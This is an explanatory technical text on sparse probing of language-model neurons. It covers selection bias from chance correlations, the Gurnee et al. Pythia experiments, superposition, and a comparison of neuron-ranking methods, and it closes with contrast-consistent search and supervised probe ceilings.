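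Some researchers merge the two stages into one training run. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, probed an image classifier for two concepts, snakes and places where fine detail gives way to coarse detail. They trained a dense probe for half of the planned passes through the data, set all but the k largest weights to zero, froze the zeros and continued training the rest. The continued training serves as the refit, but the ranking comes from a half-trained probe. If that probe has no L1 penalty, near-duplicate units may share their weight and all rank low. Accuracy generally rose with k but stayed well below that of the dense probe. The second concept had only 20 validation images, so each image changed accuracy by five percentage points.

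### Chance correlations

The score must come from held-out data because some irrelevant neurons will match the training labels by chance. In a sample of n examples, an irrelevant neuron's measured correlation with the label has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.07 for 200 examples. For normally distributed data, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of the squared correlation, a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. A single irrelevant neuron therefore rarely reaches a correlation of 0.2, but the largest correlation among 10,000 independent ones is typically four standard deviations from zero, or about 0.28.

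Several irrelevant neurons together can correlate with the target even more strongly by chance. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, consider the best linear combination of s variables chosen from p independent variables that are unrelated to the target. If R is the combination's correlation with the target over n examples, then for large n, nR² behaves like the sum of the s largest of p squared standard normal values. With 200 examples and 10,000 neurons, this gives a correlation of about 0.58 for the best five neurons. If half the sentences are in the past tense and the activations are roughly normal, correlations of 0.28 and 0.58 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.84. A probe with an AUROC of 0.84 looks respectable, although none of these neurons carries any information about tense.

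Refitting makes such chance fits look better. Fan and colleagues used the lasso to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. The lasso selected 25 of them, and its fitted values had a correlation of 0.90 with the gene's measured activity. Refitting on those 25 raised the correlation to 0.92. They point out that such a correlation means little unless we know how high a correlation the best 25 of 47,292 irrelevant variables could reach by chance.

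A common mistake is to choose the neurons using all 200 examples before splitting them into training and test sets. A neuron with a chance correlation of 0.28 over the whole sample has, on average, about the same correlation in each half, so the probe also does well on the test half. If the experimenter instead chooses neurons using only 100 training examples, the largest chance correlation in those examples is higher, about 0.39, but that neuron's expected correlation in the other 100 is zero.

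scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, a guide for users of a machine-learning library, demonstrates the mistake on data of exactly this size, with random features and random labels. Selecting on all the data inflates the accuracy. In Inria's *Solution for Exercise 01*, a teaching exercise that also uses random data, selection on the training set alone leads to an accuracy of 0.52, about as good as tossing a coin.

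The experimenter can safely refit on the same examples used to select the neurons. Neurons that were selected because of chance correlations with the label will get weights that are too large, which may lower the held-out score but does not inflate it. This effect shrinks as the number of labeled examples grows. With 10,000 examples, the largest chance correlation among 10,000 irrelevant neurons is only about 0.04.

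Choosing the best layer by test score adds a milder bias. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a paper about selecting genes for diagnosis, distinguishes two errors. The severe one is choosing genes using the validation samples as well as the training samples. The milder one is building several candidate sets from the training samples, picking the set that scores best on the validation samples, and treating that score as an unbiased estimate. A researcher who probes every layer and reports the highest test score makes the milder error.

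Suppose the probe on each of 32 layers has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set estimates it with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.84. The probes share the same test sentences, so their errors are correlated and the actual excess over 0.80 should be smaller. The experimenter can remove this excess by choosing the layer on the validation set and scoring only the chosen probe on the test set.

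### The score at each k

Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. The concepts were grouped into ten collections, including the language of parliamentary speeches, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

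To save computation, the experimenters began with the 1,024 neurons in each layer that had the largest mean difference. They then trained a probe with an elastic-net penalty, kept the neurons with the largest absolute weights and retrained on those, repeating this with smaller sets from k = 256 down to k = 1. For each k they reported the held-out F1 of the best layer, so the scores include some of the layer bias.

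Averaged across all the models and concepts, the F1 with L1 selection was 0.82 at k = 1, 0.87 at k = 3 and 0.91 at k = 8. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.57, 0.66 and 0.76. One selected neuron beat eight random ones, and adding seven more selected neurons raised the score by only 0.09. But the random neurons' score rose with k too, so a rising score does not by itself show that the procedure has found a special group of neurons.

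Belloni and Chernozhukov's benchmark helps to explain why such curves flatten. For a least-squares fit on k variables, the error is at most

c_k² + σ²k/n,

where c_k² is the smallest error that any k variables can achieve, σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of training examples. The first term falls as k rises. The second is the cost of estimating k coefficients from limited data, and it rises. An extra neuron is worth including only if it reduces the first term by more than σ²/n. On the training data, the fit can only improve as neurons are added, but on held-out data the curve may level off or turn down. The turning point therefore depends on the number of labels as well as on the network, and a larger dataset can justify a larger k for the same concept.

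Some concepts need far more than a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate true statements from false ones, hoping to find a neuron for falsehood. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about k = 1,024, when it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe was detecting the model's uncertainty at an unexpected word rather than falsehood. Sparse probes also did poorly on prefixes and suffixes, though dense probes were fairly accurate. These features depend only on the current token, whose embedding already contains the information, so the network may gain little from dedicating neurons to them.

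### Three neurons for "social security"

The compound-word experiment shows how a probe can score well at k = 1 despite superposition. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meanings differ from those of their separate words. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with a different word followed by its second word. The probes read the activations at the last token.

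Many single neurons separated these passages almost perfectly, but this was not enough to show that "social security" has its own neuron. When the experimenters recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text, they found that the neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The probing data had not revealed this because every negative example contained one of the compound's own words.

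The strongest activations can also mislead in another way. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to "prime factors" and to many other phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would not have guessed that the neuron helped identify "prime factors".

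In the one-billion-parameter model, three neurons in the same layer all fired for "social security" but mostly did not fire when either word appeared in other combinations. Each also fired for other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample.

For example, suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 1 for "social security" and 1.5 for one unrelated phrase, which is different for each neuron. No cut-off on a single neuron can accept "social security" and reject that neuron's unrelated phrase. But the three activations sum to 3 for "social security" and 1.5 for each unrelated phrase, so a cut-off of 2 on the sum works.

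The method relies on the unrelated phrases never occurring together, since two at once would also sum to 3. Compound words meet this condition because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes compound words especially suitable for superposition.

They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights, using a construction that spaces n mutually exclusive features evenly around a two-dimensional circle of radius α. To read a feature, the network projects the input onto that feature's direction, scales the result by α, adds a constant b and applies ReLU. For five features, α² = 1.45 and b = −0.45 work. The active feature's output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours are 72 degrees away, so they give 1.45 × cos 72° − 0.45 ≈ 0. The other two give negative numbers, which ReLU sets to zero, so the negative constant removes all the interference.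 With ten features, α² must rise to 5.2 and b must fall to −4.2, so tighter packing needs larger weights and more negative constants.

In all seven models, this pattern of large input weights and large negative constants was much stronger in the early layers than in the later ones. This evidence is indirect, because the construction describes compression in the residual stream and assumes as many neurons as features.

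### Neurons and random directions

If the network represents a concept with individual neurons, those neurons should predict it better than arbitrary directions do. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the compound words in four early layers of the one-billion-parameter model. They multiplied each activation vector by a random square matrix, so each new coordinate was a random mixture of all the neurons. A dense probe without a penalty can do equally well before and after this change, because its weights can incorporate the inverse of the matrix. If sparse probes perform differently after the change, the difference must therefore come from the choice of axes.

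For both the neurons and the random mixtures, they took the 100 coordinates with the largest mean difference, trained a probe on each one alone and compared the best 50. They averaged the results over five random matrices. The neurons had higher F1 scores, which supports the theory that the nonlinear function gives these axes a special role. Usually one to five neurons scored clearly higher than the others, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well. A small k can be enough for classification even when many other neurons respond to the same compound.

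The experimenters also plotted the probes' logistic loss on test data against k. The loss fell as a power law up to a kink, after which more neurons brought no improvement. They suggest that the kink may indicate how many neurons the network uses for a compound. However, the curves for the random mixtures also had a kink, which no small group of dedicated neurons can explain. The size of the training set may be part of the reason, since the added error from estimating more weights eventually cancels the benefit of using more neurons.

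Gurnee and colleagues think this experiment understates the advantage of neurons, because its negative examples are easy to reject. For the full set of concepts, they instead compared the selected neurons with k random directions. That comparison favors the selected neurons both because they lie on the network's own axes and because they are the best of a large pool. The compound-word experiment is fairer because it selects the best coordinates on both sides.

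### Larger models

Larger models tended to represent concepts with fewer neurons, but the trend varied between collections. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as the models grew. Model size made hardly any difference for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

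Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations, one for why a probe may need fewer neurons in a larger model and one for why it may need more. The first is that a network learns features roughly in order of how much they improve its predictions, and a larger network learns more of them. Even a small model learns about nouns and verbs, but perhaps only a large one has room for a neuron for a fact about people. The second is that large models split broad features into narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, whereas a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and online text capitalized for emphasis. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the larger model, even though that model represents the text in more detail.

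The trend towards single neurons in larger models may arise partly because they have more neurons to choose from. The smallest model has 12,288 neurons in six layers and the largest has 524,288 in 32. With more neurons, it is more likely that one happens to line up with a concept, even if training did not produce a neuron dedicated to that concept. Held-out data cannot correct for this, because the neuron really does predict the concept. Taking the maximum over more layers also inflates the larger model's score slightly. All seven models belong to one family, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of the time.

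### Superposition, union or composition

Suppose a probe for some concept has an F1 of 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.98 at k = 3. Superposition could explain this, as with "social security", but Gurnee and colleagues describe two other arrangements that produce the same curve.

The concept may be a union of narrower ones. Suppose a network has separate neurons for soccer, basketball and baseball players, and each group makes up a third of the athletes in the data. If each neuron fires only on its own group, it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5, while the three neurons together cover every athlete.

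The concept may instead be a composition of several broader concepts that must all be present. A network could represent living female soccer players with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. Each neuron fires for every positive example, so its recall is 1. If it also fires for two negative examples per positive, its precision is 0.33 and its F1 is again 0.5.

| | Each neuron alone | On a positive example | Other inputs that activate a neuron |
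|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | high recall, low precision | all three fire together | unrelated phrases |
| Union | low recall, high precision | usually only one fires | few |
| Composition | high recall, low precision | all three fire together | examples of one broader concept |

Precision and recall can already suggest a union, and the experimenter can confirm it by checking that the neurons fire on different positive examples. The constant in the refitted probe also helps distinguish a union from a composition. If the activations are 0 or 1 and all three weights equal w, a union needs a constant above −w, so that one active neuron is enough for a positive answer. A composition needs a constant between −3w and −2w, so that all three must be active.

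These checks do not distinguish composition from superposition, because the neurons fire together in both. The experimenter has to find out what else activates each neuron. They can run the model on a large, varied body of text and compute the neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. If the soccer neuron also fires for goalkeepers, leagues and stadiums, it represents a broader concept, whereas a mixture of unrelated phrases suggests superposition. The experimenter can also label the suspected parts and train a probe with k = 1 for each. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that tracked whether a person was male or female and whether the person was alive.

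Even when the parts are clear, the probe may be combining them itself. It can score highly by adding up the neurons for living people, women and soccer, though the network may never combine them.

The checks can also change the description of a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent particular types of athlete, but the average activations for each token showed that these neurons responded to words about the sport in general. The apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to represent Canada. A neuron they found when looking for passive verbs had high recall but low precision, because it also fired on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. Another, found when looking for verbs in general, had high precision but low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. The behaviour of both neurons is fairly regular, but it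 doesn't match standard grammatical categories.

A neuron's output weights provide separate evidence. Multiplying them by the matrix that converts the residual stream into scores for the next token shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Neurons that fired on punctuation at the end of a sentence raised the scores of most capitalised words and lowered those of most lower-case ones. The main exceptions were lower-case words such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests these neurons also help the model write web addresses, where a full stop often comes before a name.

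All of this works better with a complete set of neurons, but the L1 penalty tends to leave out near-duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues recommend iterative pruning, which means removing the selected neurons and rerunning the procedure to find others that carry the same information. This still misses combinations of neurons that span several layers, because each probe reads only one layer.

Evidence about one concept can show that it shares neurons with others, but superposition is a claim about the whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues support this wider claim with a counting argument. They estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about five million neurons, and think it has probably learned information about more people than that. Most names consist of several tokens, so recognising each combination requires some nonlinear step, and there would not be enough neurons for each person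 to have a separate one.

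## Other ways of picking the neurons

An L1 penalty evaluates all the neurons together. Some simpler methods score each neuron separately, while others search over sets of neurons. Any of these methods can replace the L1 penalty in the selection stage, and the refit afterwards stays the same.

### Scoring each neuron alone

Mean-difference selection computes each neuron's average activation with and without the concept, then keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute differences. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) proposed it in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* as a ranking that uses no classifier, so a classifier's weaknesses cannot affect it. It is also very fast, since it only requires computing averages and sorting them.

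Mean difference typically errs because it ignores the scale of each neuron's activations. Suppose half the sentences are in the past tense. One neuron's average activation is 1.0 higher in the past tense, but its activations have a standard deviation of 10. Another's average is only 0.5 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Mean difference ranks the first neuron above the second, although the first has a correlation of 0.05 with tense and the second has a correlation of 0.5.

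The F-statistic avoids this error by dividing the variation between the two class averages by the variation within the classes. For two classes and n examples,

F = (n − 2)ρ² / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the neuron's correlation with the label. F therefore ranks neurons by absolute correlation, as mean difference does on standardised activations. The neuron at the top is also the one that enters first under a very strong L1 penalty.

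Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits:

I = Σ p(a, z) log₂ [p(a, z) / (p(a) p(z))].

Mutual information can detect relationships that averages miss. If a neuron is at 0 for every past-tense sentence and at −1 or 1, equally often, for the others, its mean difference is zero but its activation determines the tense. If the two classes are the same size, the mutual information is one bit. A linear probe can't use this neuron, though, because no single cut-off separates 0 from both −1 and 1. Choosing neurons by mutual information can therefore fill places in a k-sparse probe with neurons that only a nonlinear classifier could use. Mutual information is also harder to compute, since activations are continuous and their probabilities have to be estimated. Gurnee and colleagues used an approximation based on the distances between neighbouring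 activations.

### A pair that works only together

Sajjad and colleagues point out that such methods do not model groups of neurons that work together. Suppose past-tense and other sentences are equally common, and neuron B responds to something unrelated to tense, such as sentence length, with four values that are equally common in both classes. Neuron A's response is B's plus 1 for past-tense sentences and B's minus 1 for the others.

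| Neuron B | Neuron A, past tense | Neuron A, not past |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | −4 |
| −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

B alone contains no information about tense. A alone has a correlation of 0.41 with tense and a mutual information of 0.25 bits, because only the values 4 and −4 determine the tense. But A − B is always 1 in the past tense and −1 otherwise, so a linear probe on both neurons classifies tense perfectly.

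Two more neurons, C and D, are each 1 for 80 per cent of past-tense sentences and 20 per cent of the others, and 0 otherwise. Their errors are independent. Each has a correlation of 0.6 and a mutual information of 0.28 bits, so both scores rank C and D first, then A, then B. With k = 2, a probe on C and D is right 80 per cent of the time, no better than C alone. Mean difference on the raw activations would rank A first because its scale is larger, but would still leave out B.

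An L1 probe with a strong penalty makes the same mistake, since C and D are the first neurons to get nonzero weights as the penalty weakens. With a weak enough penalty, the probe gives A a positive weight and B a negative one, because only their difference classifies every sentence correctly.

### Using a probe's weights

Gurnee and colleagues use adaptive thresholding, which repeatedly refits the probe on smaller and smaller sets of neurons. The repeated refitting matters when neurons carry overlapping information. Suppose two identical neurons share a weight of 0.6, so each gets 0.3, and two unrelated neurons have weights of 0.4 and 0.35. Cutting straight to k = 1 keeps the neuron with weight 0.4. If the set is first cut to three, one of the duplicates is removed, and the next fit gives the other a weight of about 0.6, so it ranks first.

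The method needs one fit per step, on fewer and fewer neurons, and a single run gives a probe for every k along the way. It cannot bring back a neuron it has dropped, so an early mistake affects all the smaller sets.

SHAP values offer another way to rank the neurons in a trained probe. They come from game theory and divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For a linear probe whose missing inputs are filled in from the data, the calculation reduces to

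SHAP value of neuron j = w_j (a_j − average a_j).

Another way to rank neurons is to train a dense probe, multiply each neuron's weight by its activation's distance from the mean, and average the absolute value over the examples. A neuron with a weight of 0.1 whose activations are on average 8 away from their mean scores 0.8, while one with a weight of 5 and an average distance of 0.08 scores 0.4. This corrects for scale in much the same way as standardising the activations before comparing weights. It takes little more compute than training the dense probe, but it has the same faults as that probe. For example, near-duplicate neurons can rank low because the probe splits the weight between them.

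### Searching for the best set

Optimal sparse probing looks for the set of k neurons with the lowest training loss and tries to prove that no other set is better. Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm from *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017), which treats the choice as a convex problem with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron. Each set the algorithm evaluates gives a lower bound, called a cutting plane, on the loss of all the others, so it needs to evaluate only some of the sets.

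The bound is easiest to write for half the squared error plus an L2 penalty of (μ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …). After fitting the probe on one set, the algorithm computes for every neuron

g_j = (Σ r a_j)² / (2μ),

where r is the probe's error on each example. Convexity guarantees that any other set has a loss of at least the current loss, minus g_j for each neuron added, plus g_j for each neuron removed.

Suppose there are four neurons and k = 2. The set {A, B} has a loss of 100, and the values of g are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D. Replacing B with D gives a loss of at least 100 + 2 − 4 = 98, the lowest bound of any pair. The next lowest is 99, for {B, D}. The algorithm therefore fits {A, D}. If its loss is 98.8, the search ends after fitting two of the six pairs, because the other four all have losses of at least 99.

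When μ is small, the values of g are large and the bounds rule out very little, so Gurnee and colleagues often had to set the L2 penalty fairly high to get an answer in reasonable time. Their probe was a support vector machine, which has a different loss but allows the same kind of bound. The proof of optimality holds only for the chosen loss and penalty on the training data, so it doesn't guarantee the best F1 on new examples.

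Bertsimas and colleagues report exact solutions within minutes for problems with tens of thousands of examples and features. In their simulations, the algorithm found exactly the right features once it had enough examples, but below that threshold it was slow and chose the wrong ones. Under certain assumptions, they show that this threshold grows at most in proportion to k log(p − k), where p is the number of features. On a gene dataset, their two sparse classifiers used 50 and 30 genes and were about as accurate as the lasso, which used 171. A two-stage L1 probe would shorten the lasso's list before refitting, so this comparison exaggerates the difference for probing.

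### The Gaussian probe

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) distrust rankings based on weights because the weights depend on the variance of the neurons, the correlations between them and the penalty. They prefer to judge a set of neurons by how well a probe that uses it predicts held-out labels. A greedy search does this by adding one neuron at a time, always the one that improves the prediction most. But choosing 50 of BERT's 768 output coordinates this way means training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes.

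Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. It models the activation vectors for each label value v, such as past or present tense, as a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v. For a set of coordinates C, Bayes' rule gives

p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C),

where N is the normal density and h_C contains only the coordinates in C. To get a probe on coordinates 3 and 7, the experimenter takes those two entries from each mean and the matching two-by-two block from each covariance matrix. Nothing has to be refitted. A logistic probe has no such shortcut, because its best weights change when neurons are removed.

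They tested the method on grammatical properties in 36 languages. On average, about 35 coordinates of BERT's final layer were enough, and adding more helped little. For fastText, an older system whose word vectors do not depend on context, about ten were enough.

The probe works badly on coordinates that are not normally distributed. In some cases, its estimate of the information in a set fell as the search added coordinates, although the true amount cannot fall. Each covariance matrix also has 295,296 separate entries for 768 coordinates, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed a Bayesian prior to keep the estimates stable. A greedy search can also miss pairs. In the earlier example, a search that starts with C cannot reach the perfect pair at k = 2.

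The Gaussian probe can also draw curved boundaries between classes. For example, it could use a neuron whose activation is 0 for the past tense and −1 or 1 otherwise, because the two classes have different variances. A high score from the Gaussian probe therefore does not show that a linear probe could do as well.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption of normality. Its method trains one linear probe while repeatedly sampling sets of coordinates and setting the rest to zero, which produces weights that work reasonably well for any set. On 29 grammatical properties in six languages, this probe generally found more information than either the Gaussian probe or Dalvi and colleagues' linear classifier. For grammatical number in English, all three methods took seconds or minutes, whereas retraining a probe for every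 candidate set took hours.

### The comparison on Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues compared five selection rules and random choice on all their concepts and Pythia models. The table gives each method's running time in seconds and its held-out F1 at the best layer, averaged over models and concepts.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
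| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

They conclude that the top methods are always within 1 per cent of each other. This is true of the leaders at each k, but the gap between the best and worst of the five rules reaches two percentage points at k = 8. L1 has the lowest score of the five at k = 1 and the highest from k = 6 onwards. This is probably because the neuron with the largest weight in a joint probe is the one that contributes most alongside the others, which need not be the best neuron on its own. Mueller and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their tests.

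The optimal solver's choice was not always guaranteed to be optimal, because Gurnee and colleagues stopped the solver after one minute. It often reached this limit, especially at larger k. To save time, they also gave it only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, which still leaves about 537 million possible sets of eight.

The other rules started from the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, out of 2,048 per layer in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest. A neuron like B in the earlier example, which helps only by cancelling another neuron's irrelevant response, would probably not be among them in either model. The comparison may therefore understate how much a joint method can improve on mean difference.

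Random neurons did surprisingly well. A probe on one random neuron had an average F1 of 0.573, while always predicting "yes" would give about 0.33, based on the share of positives in each collection. Some of this gap comes from taking the best layer, but much of the information about these concepts is evidently spread across many neurons.

Given these results, L1 is a reasonable choice for a supervised baseline, but its extra computation doesn't improve the results at k = 1. Anyone comparing a single autoencoder latent with a single neuron could use mean difference instead, or train a probe on every neuron and keep the one that does best on validation data. Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters, adaptive thresholding for a wide range of k, and the optimal solver when a formal guarantee is needed. Their table has no results for adaptive thresholding, so it doesn't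 show whether its repeated fits improve on a single L1 probe.

Rules with similar scores may still choose different neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) measured how much the rankings from several methods overlap in BERT and two related models. Mean difference agreed most with the other methods. The lasso and the elastic-net method of Dalvi and colleagues were also in the top three. The Gaussian probe agreed least, though still far more than a random ranking. Agreement is some evidence that the methods respond to a real property of the network, but they can also agree because they share a flaw.

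### Good classifiers with poor rankings

Before Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, researchers usually tested a ranking with the same type of classifier that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov object that the resulting accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the classifier. High or low accuracy may therefore be due to the classifier rather than the choice of neurons.

They separated the two by training both a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the neurons from every ranking. The seven rankings were those from the linear classifier's weights, the Gaussian classifier and mean difference, the reverse of each, and a random order. They tested up to 150 of the 768 output coordinates in three layers of multilingual BERT, on grammatical attributes in nine languages. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

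In almost half of the 156 cases, the results were as one would hope, with every ranking better than random order and random order better than every reversed ranking. The other cases fell into two patterns:

- The Gaussian classifier, given random neurons or even those at the bottom of a ranking, beat the linear classifier with its own top neurons.
- The linear classifier, given random or bottom neurons, beat the Gaussian classifier with its own top neurons.

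Testing each ranking only with its own classifier would have led to the wrong conclusion in these cases. In the first pattern, for example, the Gaussian method would have seemed to rank the neurons better even if it had ranked them at random.

Part of the Gaussian classifier's strength came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this with a control task that gives each word an arbitrary label, which a classifier can learn only by memorisation. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task was smaller for the Gaussian classifier in every case. Most of the part-of-speech cases fell into the first pattern. This fits the memorisation explanation, because many function words, such as pronouns, have a fixed part of speech that a classifier can memorise.

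When both rankings were tested with the same classifier, the Gaussian ranking was still better for small sets. Even the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian probe's top neurons than with its own, and its own ranking was better only for larger k. A joint probe's weights therefore seem to be a poor way to pick the best few neurons, which is consistent with L1's low score at k = 1 on Pythia. Mean difference was decent but usually worse than the other two rankings.

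Antverg and Belinkov then compared the rankings without any classifier, by changing the chosen coordinates and checking which words the model then predicted. They shifted each coordinate towards its average for another value of the attribute, moving higher-ranked coordinates further. A shift succeeded if it changed only the attribute in the predicted word, for example from "makes" to "made". Mean difference did best in most cases. For number in Spanish at the final layer, it succeeded on 40 per cent of words by changing 80 coordinates, while the linear ranking reached 23 per cent with 150 and the Gaussian ranking 16 per cent with 140. However, this test favours mean difference, because the size of each shift is proportional to the gap between the two averages, and mean difference selects exactly the coordinates with the largest gaps. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking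 did about as well as mean difference.

Mean difference did less well in a different intervention. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used it to rank the neurons of DistilGPT2, a small language model trained to recognise names, by their response to place names. Removing a random half of the neurons lowered the F1 for recognising names from 0.443 to 0.219, a bigger drop than removing the top-ranked half caused.

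Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as an answer to the objection about classifiers and rankings. If the solver finishes, no other choice among the shortlisted neurons would lower that probe's loss, so a poor choice among them cannot explain a low training score. But this guarantee covers only 50 neurons, and the solver often ran out of time. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a different type of classifier, which might work better with other neurons.

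Two simpler features of their study answer the objection better. They trained the same kind of logistic probe on the neurons from every selection rule, so differences in their table come from the choice of neurons, not the classifier. The probes are also linear and use only a few neurons, so they have little capacity to memorise words.

### Concept neurons in a tabular model

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used two sparse probes as baselines in a search for grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that each respond to only one concept. The search covered TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, while it predicted outcomes such as intensive care for emergency patients. The concepts were diagnostic codes, and the neurons were the 192 entries of the model's embedding at each of 12 layers, 2,304 in total.

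For each concept, they ranked the neurons by mutual information. They then gave each pair of a neuron and a concept two scores:

surprisal = −log(rank / 2,304)

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all concepts.

The neuron that ranks first for a concept has a surprisal of 7.74. A neuron has a selectivity close to 1 if it ranks high for one concept and near the bottom for all the others. Among the pairs that no other pair beat on both surprisal and selectivity, the researchers chose the one that best balanced the two.

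Both baselines chose one neuron per concept. The first trained a logistic probe on all the neurons and chose the neuron with the largest average absolute SHAP value. The second trained a separate probe on each neuron and chose the neuron whose probe best fitted the labels. This second method is optimal sparse probing at k = 1, which needs no special solver because it's easy to try every neuron.

The search beat both baselines on its two scores in all four prediction tasks. The baselines could at best have tied, because the search considered every pair of neuron and concept, including those the baselines chose, and picked the pairs with the highest scores. The probes were meant to find neurons that predict a concept, whether or not those neurons also respond to other concepts.

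The highest selectivity, 0.73, was for congenital malformations among patients moved to intensive care within 12 hours. The selected neuron had a surprisal of 6.13, which corresponds to rank 5, so four other neurons held more information about congenital malformations. The search selected this one because it held relatively little about other diagnoses.

The chosen pairs were statistically significant in two of the four tasks, under a test that treats neurons and concepts as independent. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that this assumption ignores the structure of the network and the hierarchy of diagnostic codes. They also conclude that a selectivity of 0.73 is too low for a neuron to count as a grandmother cell.

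## What a supervised score does and does not bound

A probe trained with labels usually does at least as well as a method that learns without them, but nothing guarantees this. Whether the probe's score is an upper bound for such methods depends on the probe's inputs, the number of labels it is trained on and the metric used.

### The ceiling in contrast-consistent search

An early example comes from research into whether a language model's activations distinguish true answers from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a linear probe for this without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. It subtracts the average activation vector of all the "yes" statements from each of them, and does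 the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe cannot simply detect which answer a statement contains. The probe then gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the trivial answer of 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

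For comparison, Burns and colleagues used labels to train a logistic regression on the activations of both statements, and treated its accuracy as a ceiling because it had been trained with labels. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, accuracy was 83.7 per cent for the labelled probe and 71.2 per cent for CCS. It was 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer.

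CCS can work only if some direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, and the labelled probe's accuracy suggests that one exists. But that accuracy is not an upper bound on every method of getting answers from a model. For a sixth model, T0, the corrected answers were right 90.5 per cent of the time, the same as the labelled probe. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

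*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also treats logistic regression as an upper bound for CCS. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023), which extends CCS to rankings, uses supervised probes only as an upper bound.

The gap between CCS and the ceiling does not show why CCS falls short. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left within each pair after the subtraction, which may not be true. The consistency loss may also contribute little, because in Burns and colleagues' own tests, taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most gave 70.1 per cent, about a point below CCS.

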